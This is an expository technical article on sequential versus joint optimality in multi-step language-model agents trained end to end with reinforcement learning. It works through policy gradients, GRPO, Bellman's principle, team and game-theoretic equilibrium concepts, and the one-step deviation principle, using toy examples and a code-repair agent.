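# Sequential optimality in AI agents trained end to end

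## Multi-step agents and how they are trained

An AI agent works on a task over many steps. It takes an action, observes the result, and uses it to choose the next action, until it finishes or runs out of time. Most such agents now run on a large language model, a neural network that produces text, including commands that other software carries out. Developers commonly train these agents by having them attempt whole tasks, scoring the outcomes with a program, and using a training algorithm to adjust the network so that good outcomes become more frequent.

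Software repair is a typical case. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) presents an agent trained to fix faults in code repositories. Each attempt starts from a written description of the fault. The agent can run shell commands, search and open files, replace lines of code and run tests, and it ends the attempt by submitting its work. An attempt may take dozens of steps, but the only reward comes after submission, when a test suite runs on the changed code. The reward is 1 if the code passes and 0 if it does not.

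Suppose the agent opens two files, edits a function without first reproducing the fault, sees a test fail, corrects the edit, and submits code that passes. The attempt scores 1, but that score doesn't show whether each step was the right one, given the steps the agent would take later. The early edit may have been a mistake that a lucky correction fixed, or it may have been a good choice because this agent corrects itself well and loses little by trying.

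An agent is *sequentially optimal* if each of its decisions is the best one given how it decides everywhere else. An agent can succeed at a task without meeting this condition. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one coding task, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 during training while the average score of single steps fell by 0.097.

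### Policies and decision points

An *episode*, as Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, define it, is one complete attempt at a task, from a defined start to success, failure or time-out. During an episode the software agent never sees the full state of the computer it works on. It sees the task description and whatever its commands print. At step $t$ it acts on a history

$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

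where each $o$ is an observation and each $a$ an action. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, calls this arrangement a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives, for everything it may have observed, the probabilities of its next actions:

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \text{the probability of action } a \text{ when the history is } h.$$

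A *decision point* is a situation in which the agent must act, as the agent sees it. Game theorists call this an information set. For example, if two repositories differ in a file the agent has not opened, but everything it has read so far is the same in both, the agent faces the same decision point in both and must treat them alike. A *decision rule* is the part of the policy that covers one decision point, which is the list of probabilities $\pi(\cdot \mid h)$ for a single $h$. A policy is a very large collection of decision rules, most of which go unused in any one episode.

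Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the history and the tokens already written. One can therefore treat each token as an action, or treat a complete response, called a *turn*, as a single action, as *Turn-PPO* (2025) does. The second choice fits the environment better, because the environment executes a command only once it is complete. For this reason, *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places the reward at the end of the turn.

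### Return, value and advantage

The *return* of an episode is its total reward. If the episode $\tau$ has $T$ actions and the action at step $t$ earns $r_t$,

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t, \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[G(\tau)].$$

$J(\pi)$ is the average return over the episodes that the policy produces, and training adjusts the policy to raise it. For the repair agent, every reward before the last is zero, so $G$ is 0 or 1 and $J$ is the share of attempts that pass. Many formulations also multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1. Golubev and colleagues give a single reward at the end and use the plain sum.

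Three further quantities describe how things stand in the middle of an episode. The *state-value* is the reward still to come, on average, from decision point $h$ onwards if the agent follows its policy:

$$V^\pi(h) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,r_t + r_{t+1} + \cdots + r_{T-1} \mid h_t = h\,].$$

The *action-value* is the same average when the agent first takes action $a$, whatever its policy recommends, and follows the policy afterwards:

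$$Q^\pi(h,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,r_t + r_{t+1} + \cdots + r_{T-1} \mid h_t = h,\ a_t = a\,].$$

Averaging $Q$ over the policy's own action probabilities gives back $V$. The *advantage* is the difference,

$$A^\pi(h,a) = Q^\pi(h,a) - V^\pi(h),$$

or how much better the action is than the policy's average action in the same situation.

In a made-up example, an agent at one decision point edits the code immediately with probability 0.75 and runs the failing test first with probability 0.25. Episodes that continue from the immediate edit pass 40% of the time, and those that continue from the test run pass 60% of the time. The expected pass rate at that point is therefore $V = 0.75 \times 0.4 + 0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.45$. The edit has an advantage of $-0.05$, and the test run has an advantage of $+0.15$.

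Both figures depend on what the agent does next. If an agent never reads test output, it gains nothing from running the test, and the advantage of the test run would be zero, or negative because of the wasted steps. $Q$ measures how well an action turns out when this policy, including its mistakes, chooses every later action, rather than when an ideal policy does.

### Training the whole agent or its parts

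*End-to-end training* adjusts all of an agent's decision rules together, based on the return of whole episodes. In the older approach, developers assembled language-model agents from separate parts: a planning program that laid out the steps, a prompt that led the model through a fixed loop of thought, action and observation, and a database that fetched old notes when they seemed relevant. Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, write the action of such an agent as $a = f_{\text{pipeline}}(\pi_\theta)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the language model's own policy, $\theta$ is the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and $f_{\text{pipeline}}$ is the hand-written logic around the model. In the agents they call model-native, there is no outer function, so the model's policy is the agent's policy ($\pi_{\text{agent}} \equiv \pi_\theta$), and training shapes it to raise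 the return.

A team that builds an agent's parts separately can train a planner on the quality of its plans and a retriever on the relevance of what it fetches. The team can then check each part in isolation, but parts that all meet their own standards may still work badly together. End-to-end training uses one standard, the return, for every decision. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an example from Cursor's coding agent. When an episode grows too long for the model to read at once, the model summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. Training applies the episode's final reward to every token the model wrote, including the summaries, which get no separate grade. A summary that drops a crucial fact becomes less likely because the work after it tends to fail.

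The change is largely due to a shortage of examples. Training a model to imitate good behaviour requires complete records of it, and Sang and colleagues point out that these are prohibitively expensive to produce for a task such as researching and writing a report. It is often unclear what a correct record would look like. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) observes that in software engineering the correctness of a sequence of steps is ill-defined, but the quality of the final program can be measured.

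### The policy gradient theorem

Classical methods for multi-step problems take the decisions one at a time. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) describes dynamic programming as reaching a good total by solving a sequence of single-period problems, each of which is to find the best action now, given the value of what follows. Policy gradient methods, the family behind most agent training, work directly on the multi-period total. They compute how $J$ would respond to a small change in each weight, then move all the weights a little in the direction that raises $J$.

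Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved the formula for that response. With the agent's history in the place of the state, it is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} = \sum_h d^\pi(h) \sum_a \frac{\partial \pi_\theta(a \mid h)}{\partial \theta}\, Q^\pi(h,a).$$

The first factor, $d^\pi(h)$, is how often the policy visits the decision point, which here is the probability that an episode passes through $h$, because a full history can occur only once in an episode. A decision point that the policy never reaches contributes nothing. The derivative $\partial \pi_\theta(a \mid h)/\partial \theta$ is how strongly the weight affects the probability of action $a$ at that point. The last factor, $Q^\pi(h,a)$, is how good the action was, given the policy's later behaviour.

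Replacing $Q$ by the advantage $A$ leaves the sum unchanged. The replacement subtracts the same number $V^\pi(h)$ from every action's value at a decision point. The action probabilities there always add up to 1, so their derivatives add up to 0 and the subtracted terms cancel. Written with $A$, the sum shows more clearly that training pushes up the probability of actions that do better than the policy's average and pushes down the probability of the rest.

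In the invented example, half of all episodes reach the decision point, and the weight $\theta$ is the probability of running the test first. Raising $\theta$ lowers the probability of the other action by the same amount, so the derivatives of the two probabilities are $+1$ and $-1$. The contribution to the gradient is $0.5 \times (0.15 + 0.05) = 0.10$. If the agent runs the test first one percentage point more often at the decision point, its overall pass rate rises by 0.1 percentage points.

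The formula contains no derivative of $d^\pi$, which is surprising because a change in the policy also changes which situations the agent gets into. The proof by Sutton and colleagues shows why this term is absent. A change in the weights alters the value of a decision point through the action probabilities there and through the values of the decision points that come next. The second effect is also a change in value, one step later, so it can be split in the same way. Repeating this split until the end of the episode leaves only changes in action probabilities, each weighted by the chance of reaching the point where it occurs. The effect of a weight on the whole episode is therefore a sum of effects at single decision points, each computed as if the agent's later behaviour did not change.

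A gradient gives the direction for a small step and doesn't guarantee where repeated steps will end, so following it only resembles optimising each decision given the others. Sutton and colleagues proved that a version of the method converges to a locally optimal policy, or more exactly to one where the gradient is zero, but a very different policy may still be better.

Nobody can compute the sum over all histories, so algorithms estimate it from episodes that the agent runs. The simplest, REINFORCE, multiplies the return, usually minus a baseline, by the gradient of the log probability of each action taken. Two refinements dominate the training of language models, and *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes both. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to estimate $V$, and clips each update to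 keep the new policy near the old one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic. Instead, the agent attempts the same task several times, and the advantage of each attempt is its return minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

If three of ten attempts pass, GRPO assigns each passing attempt an advantage of about $+1.5$ and each failing one about $-0.65$. In the usual form, every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to a useless file search or the decisive edit.

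### How developers train language-model agents now

A model first learns to predict text, then typically goes through supervised training on examples of agents performing tasks (*Environments as Scaffold*, 2026), and finally learns from reward. For this last stage, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes rewards from checkable outcomes, such as code that passes its tests, as the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents.

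The repair agent began as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model that solved about 11% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults, and often failed because it formatted its commands wrongly. Golubev and colleagues ran it ten times on each training task, kept the 6,548 attempts that passed, and trained the model to imitate them, which raised its score to about 20%. Reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO, again with ten attempts per task, raised it to 39%. These scores are long out of date, but *Cowork-Gym* (2026) still follows supervised training with GRPO. To keep general abilities that direct training can erode, it adds a second route in which a fresh copy of the base model learns from the trained agent while acting on its own.

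The reward usually includes more than the test result. Golubev and colleagues subtract a penalty when an attempt runs past a set number of steps. *SWE-Master* (2026) uses the same pass-or-fail score but scales it by a factor when the agent runs out of time or budget before submitting. Cursor adds rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for length and for to-do items that the agent creates and then abandons. These adjustments are part of the return, so they affect which step is right. An extra check that makes success slightly more likely can still be the wrong step if the added penalty outweighs the gain.

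Some hand-built structure remains around the model. Chen and colleagues separate the agent, meaning the policy that picks actions, from its *harness*, the software that runs the loop, executes the tools and handles retries. In some systems, a separately trained value function also guides a search over actions that the language model proposes. Zhang and colleagues count this as one of two main ways to apply reinforcement learning to planning. Usually, though, one network makes all the decisions. The same weights produce the first search command, the edit, the summary and the submission, so an update that improves one will generally change the others too.

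## What it means for each decision to be optimal given the others

A repair agent that ignores test output gains nothing by running tests, and while it runs none, it gains nothing by learning to read their output. It might repair far more faults if it changed both habits together.

A two-step problem has the same structure. At each step the agent chooses A or B. The return is 1 if it chooses A both times, 2 if B both times, and 0 if the choices differ. Choosing B twice is best. What the agent can observe at the second step determines whether it has a reason to move towards choosing B twice by changing one decision at a time.

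### When the second step sees the first

Here the agent has three decision points: the start, the point after A and the point after B. A deterministic policy specifies one action at each, so there are eight policies.

Under the policy "A, then always A", choosing A at the start leads to a return of 1. Choosing B would lead to 0, because the policy chooses A after B, so A is the better choice. After A, choosing A again earns 1 and choosing B earns 0, so A is again right. Every decision the agent makes is the best available given the rest of the policy, yet it earns 1 when it could earn 2. The fault is in the rule for the point after B, where the policy chooses A even though B would earn 2. The agent never reaches that point, so the bad rule affects its return only by making B the worse choice at the start.

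Suppose we repair only that rule, so the policy becomes "A, then copy the first choice". The agent still starts with A and still earns 1, but its first decision is now a mistake because starting with B would earn 2.

Conversely, "B, then always B" earns the full 2, but its rule for the point after A is wrong, because choosing A there would earn 1 and choosing B would earn 0. Only "B, then copy" is right at all three points.

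### When the second step cannot see the first

If the agent can't see its first choice when it makes its second, the decision points after A and after B merge into one, and the agent needs only two rules. Under the policy "A, A", switching either choice alone to B lowers the return from 1 to 0, so each choice is the best available given the other. The policy still earns only 1, while "B, B" earns 2. The agent uses both rules in every episode, so this time the lower return doesn't come from an unused rule.

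Suppose the agent chooses B with probability $p$ at the first step and $q$ at the second. Its average return is

$$J = (1-p)(1-q) + 2pq.$$

The gradient with respect to $p$ is $3q - 1$, and with respect to $q$ it is $3p - 1$. Gradient steps push both probabilities down to zero if they start below one third, so the agent ends at "A, A", and up to one if they start above it, so the agent ends at "B, B". If both equal one third, A and B are equally good at both steps, so no single change helps there either, and the average return is only 2/3.

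### Four definitions

A policy $\pi$ is *jointly optimal* if no other policy the agent could have earns a higher average return, judged before the episode starts:

$$J(\pi) \ge J(\pi') \quad \text{for every available policy } \pi'.$$

Game theorists call such a policy ex ante optimal. The comparison is with policies that may differ from it in every decision rule at once, and rules that never apply in any episode don't affect the result.

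A policy is *sequentially optimal* if, at every decision point, its action is the best one given what the agent knows there and how the policy decides everywhere else. In terms of the advantage,

$$A^\pi(h,a) \le 0 \quad \text{for every decision point } h \text{ and every action } a.$$

The policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero at each decision point. If no action there has a positive advantage, every action the policy uses must have an advantage of zero, so no other action is better.

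A policy is *sequentially optimal at visited decision points* if the same inequality holds at every decision point the policy reaches with positive probability ($d^\pi(h) > 0$). The definition does not restrict what the policy does at other points.

Finally, a policy is *sequentially rational* if, from every decision point, the agent could not do better by replacing everything it does from there on:

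$$V^\pi(h) \ge V^{\pi'}(h) \quad \text{for every decision point } h \text{ and every available policy } \pi'.$$

When the agent cannot tell several situations apart, both sides of the inequality use the agent's beliefs at $h$ as the probabilities of those situations.

Sequential rationality is the strictest of the four notions. It implies sequential optimality, because changing one action is one way of changing the continuation, and it implies joint optimality, because the continuation from the first decision is the whole episode. In episodes of limited length, it is equivalent to sequential optimality for an agent that forgets nothing and can change each rule separately. The notions differ in the two-step problem as follows.

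| Policy | Average return | Jointly optimal | Sequentially optimal at visited points | Sequentially optimal | Sequentially rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Second step sees the first* | | | | | |
| A, then always A | 1 | no | yes | no | no |
| A, then copy | 1 | no | no | no | no |
| B, then always B | 2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| B, then copy | 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| *Second step cannot see the first* | | | | | |
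| A, A | 1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| B with probability 1/3 at each step | 2/3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| B, B | 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### Bellman's principle of optimality

The mathematician Richard Bellman wanted to avoid listing every possible sequence of decisions and computing the return of each. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954), he argued that a decision maker needs only a rule that gives the next decision for the current state. His principle of optimality requires that, whatever the first decisions were, the rule's remaining decisions form an optimal policy for the state that the first ones produced.

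Let $f_N(s)$ be the best return available from state $s$ with $N$ decisions left, and let $T_k(s)$ be the state that decision $k$ leads to. The principle then gives

$$f_N(s) = \max_k f_{N-1}(T_k(s)).$$

In the two-step problem, the calculation starts with the last decision. With one decision left, the best return is 1 after A and 2 after B. With two left, the best return is the larger value, 2, so the agent should start with B. Because the calculation sets the rule for what to do after A before establishing that the agent will never reach that point, it gives "B, then copy" rather than "B, then always B".

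Bellman defined an optimal policy as the one most advantageous by some chosen criterion. If the criterion is the return from the start, "B, then always B" is optimal, but it is a counterexample to his principle of optimality as he worded it, because the policy would choose wrongly after a first choice of A. The principle holds without exception if "optimal" means best from every state, which is sequential rationality.

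The recursion also requires the decision maker to know the state. If the second decision is made without knowing the first, "after A" and "after B" have no separate values, because the same rule has to be used in both cases. Bertsekas (2021), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, calls it a fundamental distinction whether all decision makers share their information and remember all of it. If they do, dynamic programming applies. Otherwise the problem is usually far harder, and dynamic programming applies only through impractical reformulations.

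### Teams with one goal and separate decisions

Economists studied the blind version of the problem in organisations. In *Team Decision Problems*, Radner and Marschak (1955) examined teams, groups whose members share one payoff but act on different information. The obvious standard for a team is the combination of decision rules with the highest expected payoff. Under a weaker standard, a combination is *person-by-person optimal* if no member can raise the team's expected payoff by changing only their own rule. *Team and Person-by-Person Optimality Conditions of Differential Decision Systems* (2013) presents both definitions and likens the weaker one to a Nash equilibrium, the usual solution of a game between separate players, in a game where all players receive the same payoff.

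If one team member acts at each step of the blind problem, "A, A" is person-by-person optimal. The idea applies to any agent if we imagine a separate team member at each decision point. A member whose decision point is never reached cannot affect the payoff, so anything that member plans to do is optimal given the others' plans. Person-by-person optimality in this form is therefore the same as sequential optimality at visited points, as long as an episode passes through each point at most once. "A, then always A" is person-by-person optimal in this sense.

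*Centralized Versus Decentralized Team Games of Distributed Stochastic Differential Decision Systems* (2013) observes that a combination of rules that is best for the team is always person-by-person optimal too. The converse needs extra conditions. According to *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018), work by Marschak and Radner showed that a convex cost function, with some minor regularity conditions, may be enough in a static team, where no member's action affects what another observes. Any local minimum of a convex cost is also a global minimum. The cost in the two-step problem is not convex, because the average return falls from 1 to 2/3 and then rises to 2 as both members raise their probability of B together from 0 to 1. The 2018 paper also warns that a policy that no single member can improve by more than a small amount may still fall short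 of the best by much more.

Both 2013 papers defend the weaker standard by arguing that the members cannot do better because they do not tell each other their actions. That fairly describes two people who each expect A from the other and cannot confer. The argument is less convincing when someone designs both rules in advance, since the designer can pick "B, B". End-to-end training sets all the rules, as a designer does, but each term of its gradient evaluates one decision with the others fixed, as an isolated member would.

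Bertsekas (2019), in *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, ran into the same limitation while trying to reduce computation. Rollout improves a given base policy by trying every action in the current state, assuming that the base policy takes over afterwards, and picking the best. When several agents act at once, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. In his example, spiders on a grid chase a fly, and each spider has up to five moves, so ten spiders have up to about 9.8 million joint moves. Bertsekas instead lets the spiders choose in turn, each taking the earlier choices as given and assuming that the later spiders will follow the base policy. This leaves at most 50 moves to examine, and he proves that the result is never worse than the base policy.

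Turn-by-turn search may also do no better than the base policy. Bertsekas calls a policy *agent-by-agent optimal* if each agent's choice is best with the other agents' choices fixed. Suppose two agents simultaneously face the A/B choice and the base policy is "A, A". A search over all four combinations finds "B, B". Turn-by-turn search tries B for the first agent, gets 0 because the second is still set to A, and keeps A. It then keeps A for the second agent for the same reason. Bertsekas speculated that this would rarely happen in practice because people use simple base policies, which are unlikely to be agent-by-agent optimal. That reasoning is less reassuring for a policy that has already been through long training by single changes.

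In the later paper he proves convergence for two versions of policy iteration, which repeats the improvement step until nothing changes. One version converges to an agent-by-agent optimal policy. The other works on a larger set of states and converges to an optimal policy. In the earlier paper he had built such a set by adding an intermediate state for each choice a preceding agent might make. For the A/B choice, this gives the second agent one rule to follow after A and another after B. Starting from "A, then always A", the first round of improvement corrects the rule for after B, so in the second round, choosing B at the start is worth 2. The extra states help because the algorithm improves the rules at all of them, including those the current policy avoids.

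### Decisions in situations that never arise

Game theorists had a different reason to care about unused rules. A player may gain by threatening to harm an opponent who makes a certain move. If the opponent believes the threat and avoids the move, the player never has to carry it out, and the two strategies can form a Nash equilibrium. But a rational player would not carry out the threat, because doing so would hurt the player too. *Subgame perfect equilibrium* excludes such threats by requiring rational choices even at points that play never reaches (Milchtaich, 2023, *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*).

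The agent's second-step rule "after B, choose A" works like a threat because it makes B a bad first choice, but following the rule after B would forgo a return of 2. Subgame perfection therefore rejects "A, then always A". It also rejects "B, then always B".

Subgame perfection is enough when players see everything that has happened. When they don't, the best action may depend on which of several situations the player is in, so a solution must also specify beliefs. The *sequential equilibrium* that David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982 pairs strategies with a probability for each possible situation at each decision point. The strategies must be sequentially rational given those probabilities. Bayes' rule determines the probabilities from the strategies at points that play reaches, but it is undefined at points reached with probability zero. To get beliefs there, Kreps and Wilson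 alter the strategies so that every possible move has at least a small probability, compute the beliefs, and take their limit as the altered strategies approach the actual ones.

Sequential equilibrium leaves considerable freedom in what a player may believe about how an unexpected decision point was reached. In one of Milchtaich's examples, player 1 can end the game at once or choose left or right, in which case player 2 acts without seeing which. Player 1's strategy is to end the game. If player 2 does get to act, one response is best if player 1 went right, and another if player 1 went left. Sequential equilibrium allows the response to right because some permitted belief supports it. Milchtaich finds this too lenient, since the opposite belief is just as reasonable, and proposes keeping only strategies that are sequentially rational under every permitted belief. Some games have no solution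 under this stricter requirement.

A single agent mostly escapes the difficulty if it has *perfect recall*, meaning that at every decision point it remembers everything it observed and did before. Situations that such an agent cannot tell apart all follow the same sequence of its own actions. Their relative probabilities therefore depend only on other players' moves, as Milchtaich notes, and a lone agent's only other player is chance. For example, a repair agent that never opens a certain file still has definite odds for what it would find there, determined by how the tasks came about. So $Q^\pi(h,a)$ is well defined even at points that the policy avoids but the agent could reach. Without perfect recall this reasoning fails, as in the blind two-step problem, where the agent's only basis for believing at the second step that it chose A is its own policy.

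Sequential rationality also lets an agent that reconsiders replace its whole continuation strategy, whereas sequential optimality lets it change only its present action. Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, note that approaches built on actions and approaches built on strategies agree when players have perfect recall and can diverge when they do not. They also report an objection from Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, who found it hard to justify the assumption that an agent cannot change its future actions. The assumption is reasonable for a language-model agent in the middle of an episode, because its weights are fixed until the episode ends. The agent can write itself a plan that alters what it does later, but the plan becomes part of the history, and $Q$ already includes its effect. The objection is stronger during training, when one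 update can change many decision rules.

### Which changes to test a policy against

Each definition so far compares a policy with altered versions of itself, and they differ in which alterations they allow. Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues (2020), in *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play*, build a theory of learning around that choice. They call an alteration a *deviation*, which is a function $\phi$ that turns any policy into a modified one. A learner plays $T$ rounds with policies $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_T$, perhaps alongside other players who are also changing. If $J_t$ is the expected return in round $t$ given what the others did, the learner's regret for not having applied $\phi$ throughout is

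$$R_T(\phi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ J_t(\phi(\pi_t)) - J_t(\pi_t) \right].$$

The learner is *hindsight rational* with respect to a set of deviations if none of them would have raised its average return, or if the possible gain per round shrinks to zero as play continues. For one fixed policy in a fixed environment, the condition is that no deviation in the set raises $J$.

Morrill and colleagues explain the main types of deviation using a driver with a recommended route through a city. In an *external* deviation, the driver replaces the route with another. In a *causal* deviation, the driver follows the recommendations to some part of the city and ignores them from then on. In an *action* deviation, the driver departs from them at a single intersection and then follows them again. In a *counterfactual* deviation, the driver ignores them until reaching a chosen part of the city and follows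 them afterwards. The "blind" form of this deviation also fixes the action at the chosen point.

An action deviation from "A, then always A" can switch one choice, which earns 0. An external deviation that switches to B throughout earns 2, as do a causal deviation that takes effect at the start and a counterfactual deviation that plays B to reach the point after B and plays B again there. Of the four kinds of deviation, the policy withstands only action deviations. A fixed policy is jointly optimal exactly when it withstands every external deviation, and sequentially optimal at visited points exactly when it withstands every action deviation.

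Larger changes do not always make a better test when the policy is correlated with something else. In one of the paper's games, player one privately picks normal or upgraded seats, which cost the same, and then both players choose between two events. Player one gets nothing unless they meet. With normal seats, meeting is worth 2 to player one at their favourite event and 1 at the other. An upgrade adds 1 to either value. Both players receive outside advice to go to the same event, with each event recommended half the time. Player one is also always advised to take normal seats, and averages 1.5 if both players follow the advice.

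The obvious improvement is an action deviation in which player one upgrades and keeps following the advice about events, which yields 2.5. Under a causal or external deviation, player one must commit to a fixed plan after departing from the advice, so player one meets the other player only half the time and averages at most 1.5. By comparing such cases, Morrill and colleagues conclude that no type of test that is practical to compute covers all the others.

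Revan MacQueen found that counterfactual deviations also have a gap, since they do not cover all external deviations. *Hindsight Rational Learning for Sequential Decision-Making* (Morrill, 2022) lists a correction to the original publication, which had stated that they do. In MacQueen's game, the player can stop at once for a payoff of 1, or continue. After continuing, the player sees one of two signals, which a fair coin can determine, and then chooses left for $-2$ or right for $+2$. Suppose the policy is to stop, and to go left after either signal if it continues. A counterfactual deviation can continue and correct the choice after one signal but not both, for an average of 0, which is worse than stopping. Always continuing and going right, which is an external deviation, would earn 2.

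Applying the test from each decision point as well as from the start reveals the error, because going right instead of left at either signal gains 4. Morrill and colleagues call the resulting standard *observable sequential rationality*. It doesn't apply at points that the other players or chance rule out, since nobody can experience those, but it does apply at points that only the agent's own policy avoids, such as the point after B.

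Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), an algorithm for solving two-player games such as poker, can do well on one test of optimality and fail another in practice. Morrill and colleagues ran it against itself in a form of rock-paper-scissors where a tie counts as a loss for both players and player one also earns a small bonus for privately guessing whether the opponent will choose rock. They measured how much the best causal or action deviation would have improved on CFR's average play, and found that this amount did not keep shrinking over the rounds. CFR values each guess as if the player had always made the move before it, so it cannot use the information its own move carries about the opponent's in that pattern of play.

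The main argument for testing small changes is that it takes less computation. If an agent makes five binary choices and sees all the earlier ones, it has 31 decision points and about 2.1 billion deterministic policies, but only 31 ways to change a single action in a given policy. For action and counterfactual deviations, an algorithm has to check only one changed action at each decision point, according to *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* (2022). Causal deviations require more checks, because the deviation might have begun at any earlier decision point.

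Standard policy gradient methods implicitly choose the option that takes less computation. Morrill and colleagues show that, when the policy stores separate probabilities for each decision point, these methods are hindsight rational with respect to blind action deviations, which change one action without regard to what the policy would have done there. Each term of the policy gradient likewise concerns a single decision, so an agent trained this way can settle on "A, then always A", where no term will increase the probability of B.

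## When the best overall policy also makes each decision optimally

Changing any single action doesn't improve the policy "A, then always A", yet it earns only half of what the agent could earn. By contrast, under fairly weak assumptions, a policy with the highest possible return makes no mistakes in the situations it actually reaches.

### From the best policy to its decisions

Suppose a policy $\pi$ reaches decision point $h$ with positive probability, and some action $a$ has a positive advantage there. Let $\pi'$ be the policy that takes $a$ at $h$ and agrees with $\pi$ everywhere else. Until an episode reaches $h$ the two policies behave alike, so they reach it equally often. At $h$ the new policy gains $A^\pi(h,a)$ on average, because the agent goes back to following $\pi$ afterwards. Episodes that miss $h$ don't change at all. Hence

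$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = d^\pi(h)\, A^\pi(h,a) > 0,$$

and $\pi$ was not jointly optimal after all. A jointly optimal policy therefore has no better action available at any point it visits.

In the invented repair example, half of all episodes reach the decision point, and running the failing test first has an advantage of 0.15. An agent that always ran the test there would have a pass rate 7.5 percentage points higher, so the original agent can't be the best if that alternative is available.

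The argument relies on four premises. One is that the agent has *free decision rules*, meaning that it can change any one rule without changing the others. Otherwise $\pi'$ may not be available to the agent, and the best available policy may include a bad action because the network can't drop it without making another decision worse.

The goal must also stay the same during the episode, so that the advantage at $h$ and the return from the start count the same rewards in the same way. If the agent's goal shifts towards finishing quickly midway through the episode, the best action under the new goal may lower $J$.

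The world must react only to the agent's actions. Suppose a user knows how the agent behaves at $h$ and decides on that basis whether to send it there. Changing the rule at $h$ then changes how often the agent reaches $h$, so the equation above no longer holds.

Finally, $d^\pi(h)$ must be positive. If it is zero, correcting the rule at $h$ gains nothing, however bad the rule is.

The equation holds without perfect recall. When one decision point covers several situations, $A^\pi(h,a)$ is an average over them, weighted by how often the policy leads to each. But each episode must pass through $h$ at most once, because if an agent returns to $h$ without noticing, any change to its rule there applies on both visits.

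A jointly optimal policy may have bad rules at points it never visits, but a designer can repair them without lowering the return. The designer works back from the last step, replacing each bad rule with the best action given the rules already repaired. This turns "B, then always B" into "B, then copy", and the return stays at 2. So with perfect recall and decision rules that can be chosen freely, at least one jointly optimal policy is also sequentially rational.

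Random starting points can make this repair unnecessary. Bhandari and Russo show that a policy has the best average result over random starting states exactly when it is optimal from every possible starting state, except for a set of states with total probability zero. If episodes could start in any state, the policy with the best average result would therefore be optimal from every state, with the same exception. Language-model agents usually start from a task description, so the result covers only their first decision on each task.

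### From good decisions to the best policy

The converse requires a theorem called the *one-step deviation principle*, or one-shot deviation principle. Ray, in *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, credits it to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming. Game theorists later adopted it, but it is fundamentally a result about one decision maker. Battigalli (2026), in *Rational Planning in Multistage Games*, presents it that way, for a player with fixed probabilistic beliefs about what the others will do.

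If changing a single action doesn't help at any decision point, visited or not, then no larger change helps either. This principle means that sequential optimality implies sequential rationality, and so joint optimality. For episodes of limited length, the proof works backwards from the end.

Let $\pi$ be sequentially optimal and let $\pi'$ be any other policy. At a decision point with one action left, the whole continuation is that one action, so sequential optimality already gives $V^{\pi'}(h) \le V^\pi(h)$. Now assume the inequality holds at every point with at most $k$ actions left, and take a point $h$ with $k+1$ left. If $h'$ is the next decision point and $r$ the reward on the way there,

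$$V^{\pi'}(h) = \sum_a \pi'(a \mid h)\, \mathbb{E}\big[r + V^{\pi'}(h') \mid h, a\big] \le \sum_a \pi'(a \mid h)\, Q^\pi(h,a) \le V^\pi(h).$$

The first inequality holds because $V^\pi(h')$ is at least as large as $V^{\pi'}(h')$ by assumption. The second holds because no action at $h$ has a positive advantage. Repeating this argument backward to the start of the episode shows that $\pi'$ is no better than $\pi$ from any point.

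*Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (2017) uses the same kind of induction for a strict form of sequential equilibrium and concludes that one can check for it in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. For the agent with five binary choices, testing the 31 possible single-action changes to a policy is enough to show that no alternative policy does better.

Like the earlier argument, the proof assumes a fixed goal and a world that reacts only to actions. It does not need free decision rules, because a policy that is at least as good as every conceivable alternative is also at least as good as every available one. It has three further requirements.

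The chain requires $\pi$ to make good decisions even at points it never visits, because $\pi'$ may lead to a next point $h'$ that $\pi$ never reaches. "A, then always A" fails the test only at the point after B, but that one failure breaks the chain.

The proof assumes perfect recall or a fully observed state because it uses $Q^\pi$ to value the actions of $\pi'$. This is valid only if an action's value at a decision point doesn't depend on which policy led there. In the blind two-step problem, choosing A second is worth 1 if the policy chose A first and 0 if it chose B first, even though the decision point is the same.

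When agents act on beliefs about their situation, those beliefs must also be consistent from one step to the next. *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria* (Graf, Engesser and Nebel, 2024) gives a counterexample in which a player acts twice and the player's later beliefs conflict with the earlier ones. Switching the second action would lower the player's expected payoff from 2 to 0 under the later beliefs, but raise it from 1 to 2 under the earlier ones. Each action is optimal under the beliefs the player holds when taking it, yet at the earlier point the player would prefer a different plan.

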